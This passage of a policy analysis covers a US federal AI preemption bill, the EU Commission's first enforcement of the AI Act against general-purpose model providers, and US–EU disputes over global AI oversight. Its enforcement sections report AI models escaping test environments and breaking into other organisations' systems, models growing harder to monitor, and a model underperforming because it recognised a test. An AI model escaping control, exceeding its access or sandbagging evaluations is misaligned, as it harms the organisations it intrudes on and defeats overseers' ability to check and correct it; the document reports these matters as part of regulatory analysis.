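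Americans for Responsible Innovation also fears that courts could apply the clause to ordinary consumer safety. The text gives some support for this. The parts on disclosure and audits mention catastrophic risk, but the part on incidents covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum size or harm. The clause might therefore prevent a state from requiring the developer of a medical chatbot to report dangerous advice given to adults.

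Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas, so California's rules for safety staff would probably survive. The federal bill has no whistleblower protections. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the bill, notes that the sponsors dropped the protections in the June draft but kept a confidential channel through which any member of the public can report an incident. An engineer who used the channel could still lose their job.

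### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

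The deadlines for incident reports show the difference. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 June 2028 that it has lost control of a model and that this has injured someone, but there is no further imminent danger. California would require a report within 15 days, by 16 June. New York and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require one within 72 hours, by 4 June.

| State rule | Under the July clause | Under a floor, if the federal deadline stays at 72 hours |
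|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Displaced | Displaced, because it is weaker |
| New York, 72 hours | Displaced | Uncertain, because it is no stricter |
| A future state rule of 48 hours | Displaced | Survives |

Either way, California's deadline disappears and the developer has to report sooner than it does now. But under the July clause, a state that thought 72 hours was too long could only ask Congress to change it, while under a floor it could pass its own law.

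The table compares one deadline with another, but Trahan's outline leaves open whether courts should compare single rules or whole laws. California's law is weaker than the bill on deadlines and stronger on whistleblowers. If courts compared whole laws, they would have to decide which difference matters more, and companies would not know which rules applied until they did. Comparing rule by rule would be more predictable. The bill could also reduce disputes by defining "stricter" for each duty, for example as a shorter deadline or a lower threshold.

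### The industry's case and the $600 billion estimate

Technology companies want preemption mainly to avoid differing state rules. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, said at the December debate that preemption was not an end in itself and that the real question was whether the country had a "harmonized national approach". A federal floor would not guarantee one. As examples of conflict, Schruers cited laws that make websites verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. These examples do little to support the FRONTIER Act, because even the July version of the bill would let states set age verification rules.

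Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law. Courts could then apply ordinary conflict preemption where a company cannot obey both state and federal law. If Congress set the federal standard high enough, states would have less reason to add to it, and companies would have something close to a single standard.

In May, the industry group CCIA asked Connecticut governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked creating a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it.

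CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, also estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which leaves about $39 billion, or 6 to 7 per cent, from other sources. Wagener assumes that businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive without state laws, and that the government would collect more tax from the larger economy.

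The total therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, for which Wagener uses CCIA's own assumptions. If the effect were half as large and revenue fell in proportion, the estimate would drop to roughly $320 billion. The estimate is also of little use for judging the FRONTIER Act, which would displace a few safety duties on the developers of the largest models. A change to California's incident deadline is unlikely to affect whether a hospital or a bank adopts AI.

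### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, so Trahan would have to introduce hers again.

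The new majority can block any preemption bill, because Trump needs both houses to pass a statute. Its committee chairs will also be able to subpoena AI companies and officials, and could ask why Commerce restricted Anthropic's models or what the unpublished testing framework contains. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own powers.

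Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 259 representatives and 56 senators, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A new bipartisan AI caucus in the House has only a little over two dozen members. Congress needs the same votes to repeal the December order. Without them, the Justice Department can keep suing states and the FTC can adopt its statement.

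Trump has reasons to reject the revised FRONTIER Act. The July bill combined new duties on developers with something he wanted, the removal of state frontier laws. The revised bill keeps the duties but sets only a minimum that states can add to, which is far from the single light standard he asked for in March. Democrats could try attaching the bill to legislation he needs, such as the annual defence bill, though supporters of preemption tried that in 2025 and failed.

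If neither side gives way, state laws stay in force and states can pass more. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and have won full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, so the Justice Department may face more states willing to defend their AI laws in court.

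## August to December 2026: the Commission starts to enforce

On 2 August 2026, a year after the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, and has since pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for details of incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. By early December it had not announced any fines or any finding that a developer had broken the rules.

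### Asking for information

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91, it can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires the provider to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to make a request when the panel needs the information for its own work. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they say.

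The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, and again before it asks for access to a model or for corrective measures. A provider has no right to insist on one.

### Evaluating a model

The AI Office can test a model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can do so if the information it has requested is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate EU-wide risks from a model with systemic risk, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel.

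Under Article 90, the panel can issue a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. A simple majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules. The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes. The AI Office can investigate without an alert.

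*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, because a developer could otherwise see the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

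The company also has some protection. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify what it wants and by when. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their ties to any developer, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and check that they can protect confidential information. The company can object to an expert who lacks independence.

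### Corrective measures

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measures where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the training data summary and the EU representative
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

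These are requests in name only, since the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

The drafting is odd in two places. The first item leaves out Article 55, so the Commission apparently cannot use it to make a developer protect its weights better. It would have to evaluate the model first and rely on the second item, or go straight to a fine. Withdrawal, the harshest measure, has the fewest written conditions, because the text does not require an evaluation first. A court would probably expect strong evidence anyway, since EU measures must be proportionate.

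A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, under which companies often settle a case without a formal finding against them.

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the Commission must have made a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. Articles 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a company subject to such an order might argue that the Commission could not give itself this power in a procedural regulation.

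### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or does not carry out a measure. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion:

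3% × €20 billion = €600 million

This is more than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €600 million. Article 101 sets the same limit for every breach, although Christoph gives a lower one, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request or refusing access. Under Article 101, the company in the example would risk the same maximum fine for refusing to let the AI Office test its model as for failing to test the model in the first place.

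Article 101 does not set a lower maximum fine for small companies, unlike the article on fines for AI systems. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory face a fine of €15 million, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, plus annexes. The company can then see the Commission's file with other firms' secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full documents. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

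The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court. A developer that answers a request and hears nothing for two years could still be fined.

### The requests of 24 August

Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. The letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", which he thinks made them sound less serious than they were. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a "simple" request about an AI system needs no reply, and only a false or misleading reply can lead to a fine. Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models, so a provider that ignored the letter because it was called "simple"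 could be fined.

Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security: how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how providers monitor how the models are used after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

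The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the AI Office's informal talks. The Commission asked them for the summaries and an account of how they comply with EU copyright law. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's (2026) report on Brussels' first regulatory move under the Act, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

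This was a sensible place to start because a missing summary is the easiest breach to prove. But some recipients may have a good defence if their models are old enough to qualify for the 2027 deadline.

In Mätzler's account of the requests, the AI Office assumes that a company has already checked whether its model is general-purpose and carries systemic risk, written its documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to meet the standards in the Code's three chapters. A company that waited for the first letter would have to do this work while the deadline ran. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

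### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission privately about their summer incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally.

In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned OpenAI's hack of the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Virkkunen's description closely matches the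 August safety requests, so she may have meant those rather than a new round.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a spokesperson's account summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This last question goes beyond the incidents, because a developer that cannot follow what its model is doing cannot reliably report when something goes wrong.

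Some lawyers say the Act doesn't cover these incidents because it applies only to models on the market, and these models were being tested when they escaped. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing. The official said they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

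The official's argument is hard to sustain on its own, because a company normally becomes a model's provider under the Act by supplying it, and an escaped model has not been supplied to anyone. The Commission has a better argument in its 2025 guidelines, although only a court ruling could settle the point. The guidelines treat every later version of a model by the same provider as the same model, and apply the Article 55 duties from the start of the main training run. If the escaped model was a version of one already on sale in the EU, the developer had duties towards it before the test began. If it was a new model, the lawyers' objection is much stronger.

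### How signing the Code has mattered

The Commission promised to trust signatories of the Code of Practice more than other companies and to send them fewer requests for information. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take signatories' commitments into account when it sets a fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code and still received the most searching questions reported so far. Signing has not protected them from scrutiny after a serious incident, nor should it. But it does change what the AI Office can ask, because a signatory has made specific commitments that the Office can check, such as reporting a serious security breach within five days. Meta has not signed, so the Office first has to establish what the company does instead.

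Mondaq's account suggests that, among the companies without data summaries, the AI Office chose which ones to send requests to by whether they had taken part in its informal talks. That would reward cooperation more than signing. Christoph argued in May that treating signatories visibly better would push Meta and others to sign. Other developers can't tell whether the Commission is doing this, because it has published too little about its requests.

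### The people who do the checking

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the end of July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three days later the EU announced 38 more people for the AI Office (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*). The new staff may mostly do work other than evaluating models, since the Commission's omnibus proposal had asked for exactly 38 additional people to supervise AI systems such as chatbots.

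According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The unit's 36 staff are less than a quarter of that number. Even if all 38 newcomers worked on models, the total would be 74, which is under half.

The Office can draw on outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the scientific panel had just held its first meeting and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had been appointed lead scientific adviser. The Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including one contract for evaluating AI agents.

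However, few people can test a frontier model well, and many of those who can have worked for the companies that build them. Applying the 12-month check on contracts strictly would exclude some of the most experienced candidates, but applying it loosely would leave the results open to legal challenge. Evaluations also carry risks. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen's list of organisations that had lost control of agents included independent evaluators as well as developers. An expert who receives a model's weights from the Commission therefore needs security nearly as strong as the developer's.

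### Checking what developers say

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that built it. An evaluation lets the Office repeat the company's safety tests but cannot confirm everything the company says.

Training compute, for example, depends on a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Someone with access to the weights can count the parameters, but the weights do not record the number of tokens. Suppose the developer of the earlier model, which has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, claims to have used only 4 trillion. The Commission's formula would then give 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold for systemic risk. To detect the false claim, the Office would need training logs or records of chip use, which the company also holds, or evidence from a cloud provider or an employee.

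The risk of a fine for misleading answers discourages companies from lying. It helps less when a company honestly reports the results of badly designed tests, or when its model performed below its real ability because it recognised the test. To catch these problems, the Office needs staff who can design and run tests themselves.

Its legal powers over models are also weaker than its powers over AI systems. The 2026 amendments let its officials enter premises and question staff when they investigate a chatbot, but Articles 91 to 93 do not let them do this when they investigate the underlying model. Most large developers also sell chatbots in the EU, so the Office may sometimes get relevant evidence by investigating the chatbot, though a company could object if the chatbot were only a pretext for investigating the model.

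Insiders and customers may fill part of the gap. The AI Office has a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. A start-up that never received the documentation it needs can complain directly. Mondaq expects these complaints to become an important source of investigations. That seems likely for missing documentation, but an employee is a much better source than a customer for false test results.

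### Whether enforcement is too slow

The European Commission intended a gradual start. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal compliance talks the "first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office would continue them after August, using its formal powers where talks were not enough. This approach helps a small office because companies share more with a regulator that isn't about to fine them, and OpenAI and Anthropic did report their incidents before the public knew.

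But the talks had limits even before the incidents. In spring 2026 the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, while OpenAI had offered access to a new model. The Commission could not yet compel access, so it depended on each company's goodwill. According to the IAPP, a Commission spokesperson said that once its powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

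In an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on the Commission to follow its requests by using its other powers, including evaluations, market removal and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. The signatories also argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

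Other critics worry about which risks the Commission prioritises. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who has since become co-chair of the Act's advisory forum, told Euronews (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover fundamental rights and risks to society. The August requests partly meet her concern, because most of the known recipients were asked about copyright and training data. But the later questions were all about safety incidents, and with so few staff, each investigation of an escaped agent leaves less time to investigate manipulation or discrimination.

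The complaint that enforcement is slow is weak so far. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after it gained the power. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, whose duties on the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year, although it had a larger staff and long experience from competition cases. By that standard, four months without a fine is not slow. But the Commission has not announced formal proceedings against any model developer. Frontier models also change faster than social networks, so a two-year investigation could end with a decision about a model that nobody uses any more.

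The complaint about verification is much stronger, because time alone will not solve the problem. More letters will produce more statements from developers, but the Office will be no better able to check them. It would be premature to fine companies for the summer's incidents while it is unclear whether the Act covers those incidents and whether the companies were at least negligent. The Office could evaluate a model already on sale without settling either point, because it can investigate a systemic risk without first finding a breach. It would have to consult the AI Board. Uuk expects the Board to meet next in early March 2027, but the Office could presumably consult it in writing sooner.

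## US objections to EU rules and the EU's search for a global agreement, 2025 to 2026

The developers that the AI Office has questioned most closely are American, and the US government objected to the EU's rules well before anyone could enforce them. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (GZERO Media, 2025). He also said the administration was troubled that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies (Madhani and Adamson, 2025, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*).

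The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint statement, which more than 60 countries signed, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Britain did not sign either. The statement was not binding, so the refusal changed no law, but the US had signed the declaration at the first such summit, held in Britain in 2023. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities from the speech, including avoiding excessive regulation and making American AI the global standard. Making American AI the global standard makes excessive regulation harder to avoid, because foreign rules affect more of the industry as other countries use more American AI.

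### The letter against the Code of Practice

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The letter is not public, but the Commission confirmed receiving it. According to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's report, the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to suspend the AI Act's whole staged timetable until it had dealt with American concerns. Most American complaints about European technology law are about online platforms, but this letter is the clearest known case of the US government objecting to the rules on frontier models.

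The request failed, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August. Some American companies did not share their government's view. In May an EU official told Euronews that American companies were "very proactive" in drafting the Code and had not pulled back since the change of administration. Most of the large American developers later signed it.

### Why the Act reaches American developers

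The AI Act's duties apply to providers that offer a model in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. A company that trains a model in Texas and runs it on servers in Virginia still has these duties once it offers the model to customers in Munich.

In principle, the EU regulates only what people sell there, but a developer trains one model for the whole world, so a European duty to test that model or protect its weights also affects the version Americans use. The Trump administration makes the same complaint about California's laws. Congress can override those laws but not the EU's, so the administration relies mainly on diplomacy and trade to change European law.

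Companies can also threaten to withhold products from Europe. Meta and others warned in 2025 that the EU's approach could cut the continent off from the most advanced services, according to The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025). Some products did arrive late or not at all. In June 2024 Apple held back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The features reached European iPhones in April 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for images and text in the EU because it was unsure how it could train on Europeans' data under privacy law.

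These delays were real, but they are poor evidence about the AI Act because both companies announced them more than a year before the duties on general-purpose models began, and both blamed other laws. A company that wants lighter rules also has a reason to blame regulation for a delay that has several causes. In the best-documented case of Europeans losing access to a frontier model, a June 2026 letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5.

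### The trade deal and the steel tariffs

On 21 August 2025 the US and the EU published a framework for a trade agreement, the *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025). None of its 19 points mentions the AI Act. Point 17 commits both sides to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" but does not define "unjustified". The only specific promises in point 17 are that the EU will not adopt network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate, and that neither side will charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

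In the statement, the EU did promise to work on American concerns about its deforestation law and its carbon border levy, and to propose changes to its directive on companies' supply chains. It promised nothing comparable on the AI Act, the DMA or the Digital Services Act (DSA). This suggests that the EU refused to bargain over them, or at least that the US didn't get a written concession. The German Marshall Fund (2025) notes that the statement is not legally binding.

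AI comes up in point 5, which is mostly about energy. The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt technology security requirements in line with those of the US, so that the chips don't reach "destinations of concern". In return, the US will try to make such exports easier. The purchases would make the EU more dependent on American hardware at a time when the two sides were arguing over American software.

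The dispute soon resumed. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law, and Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301, which lets the US impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. On 24 November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer came to Brussels, where ministers wanted them to lower the 50 per cent US tariff on European steel and aluminium. Lutnick offered a "cool steel and aluminum deal" in exchange for rolling back technology rules, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). He was milder with reporters, asking for a "balanced approach" rather than repeal. Greer called European enforcement "quite aggressive at times", according to Corlin's *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees* (2025).

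Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president for competition, answered that the European digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said the rules were the same for every company in the single market.

The US went further in December, when Greer's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, including the AI developer Mistral, over what it called discriminatory lawsuits, taxes and fines. A week later the State Department announced visa bans on the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. Breton had also overseen the AI Act, but American officials cited his role in the DSA.

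Nearly all of this pressure was about platform and competition law. The steel offer covered "digital rules" in general, which could include the AI Act, but the cases behind it involved the DMA and ordinary competition law. The Commission still used the DSA despite the threat, for instance to ask about nudification apps in December 2026.

### How far US pressure shaped the omnibus

Five days before Lutnick's visit, the Commission had proposed delaying part of the AI Act. Many critics saw American pressure behind the proposal, and some evidence supports this. A senior EU official told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times carried, that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. According to the same report, officials were wary of provoking the White House after earlier fears that Trump might cut off weapons or intelligence for Ukraine. Lawmakers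 who had helped write the Act were already worried in March 2025 that the Commission would dilute it under pressure from Washington and American companies, according to Fortune (2025).

However, "engaging" could mean anything from taking requests to explaining a decision already made. The proposal's content is better evidence than the spokesperson's statement that the Commission remained "fully behind the AI Act and its objectives", which would be expected in either case. In April the US had objected to the rules for general-purpose models, and the omnibus barely changed those. It mainly delayed the high-risk duties, for which the technical standards were missing, and Europeans, including some in France and Germany, had asked for that delay.

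The drafts also became stricter over time, which counts against the theory of American influence. In early November the Commission was considering a one-year grace period for generative AI systems already on the market, and no fines under the transparency rules until August 2027. The published proposal gave those systems six months, and only for marking synthetic content, and the final law cut this to four months. If the omnibus was meant to satisfy Washington, it failed immediately, since Lutnick and Greer put their demands to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who had just presented it, according to Eunews (2025).

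American pressure probably made a delay more attractive to the Commission and gave it a reason to move fast. The pressure does not seem to have been necessary for the delay, because the standards would have been just as late under a friendlier president. A critic quoted by Euronews in April 2025 explained the connection more plausibly, saying that the Commission's own "obsession with 'simplification' and 'competitiveness'" had let the lobbyists in.

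### September 2026: the call for an international body

By 2026 the EU wanted Washington to cooperate on global AI rules as well as to stop interfering with the EU's own. After the summer's incidents, it was unclear whether the AI Act covered an American model that escaped during a test. Virkkunen said in September that there was a real need for global rules because the duty to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model did not exist worldwide. The Egyptian news site El Balad's *الاتحاد الأوروبي يدعو لوضع قواعد عالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports her remarks and the German digital minister's wish for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). On 16 September Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

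Five days later Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

- companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks
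- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds

For developers that sell in Europe, the first request adds little to the AI Act and the Code of Practice. The other two go beyond European law. An incident report to the AI Office doesn't automatically reach Canada or Singapore, and no existing body can check a developer's claims in every country where the developer operates.

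Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding and leaves out the thresholds that would bring governments together. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors can count nuclear material because it is physical and scarce, and because states have agreed by treaty to let them in. An AI inspector would need records of chip use or direct access to models, and most of those records and models are in the United States and China.

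Neither country signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Britain, France, Japan and India as absent too. The 22 original signatories included von der Leyen and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Although the EU was seeking a global agreement, leaders from only eight of its 27 member states signed at first.

### The Technology Stability Board

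Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested a different model, an AI safety board along the lines of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 ministers on 22 September, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Solomon said it would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do.

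A board that only makes recommendations is much easier to create than an inspectorate, since governments can join without giving up any power. But Solomon's version would do more than the financial board it is modelled on, which leaves the inspection of individual banks to national regulators. To test an unreleased model, the board would need the developer's consent or a government able to compel access. The EU can compel access to models on its market, though sharing them with an international board might need further legal authority. The unpublished American testing framework could be another obstacle if it restricts what developers may show foreign governments.

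The board was still a proposal in November, when the campaigners who wrote to EU leaders about enforcement also asked them to support it.

### Washington's refusal

Trump responded to the calls at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to construct a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*), and compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged international cooperation.

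Kratsios has a reasonable point about accountability, since voters can remove a legislature that regulates badly but not an international agency. He proposed that each country make its own rules instead. America's representatives would legislate for Americans, he said, and "you should do the same for your people" (Anews, *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’*, 2026). But national rules do not help much against a model that escapes a test in one country and breaks into a company in another.

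Kratsios's principle is also hard to reconcile with US policy towards Europe. The US had asked the EU to suspend the AI Act, a law that Europeans' representatives passed for models sold to Europeans. In the same month as Kratsios's speech, the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said he would support a partnership on AI but that Washington would not allow regulation that stopped American companies from outcompeting China. The US was still open to some international contact. Gulf News reported that the US was discussing a channel for AI concerns with China before Trump met Xi Jinping that week. Such a channel lets two governments talk in a crisis without giving anyone else a say over their developers.

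### After the midterms

The EU renewed its effort in November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU hopes a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement more likely. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

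Congress can't make the international agreement the EU wants on its own. The president negotiates such agreements, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, more than Democrats will hold. Congress could instead pass domestic rules close to Europe's. The FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports resemble much of the Code of Practice, and similar rules would make it easier for the US and EU to share incident reports or accept each other's tests. Trump could veto that bill too, though he couldn't dismiss it as a globalist scheme.

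At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight to be in place by next year (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, although Britain did not join the September appeal.

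EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin in November, with contributions from the researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Von der Leyen's account of the meeting, in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, was largely about investment, including about €30 billion for seven large computing centres and an estimated €500 billion for "tech sovereignty". Having its own AI developers would give Europe more weight in any negotiation, but its governments would also have a domestic industry to protect. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, a few days after Trump's Super Intelligence Force is due to report.
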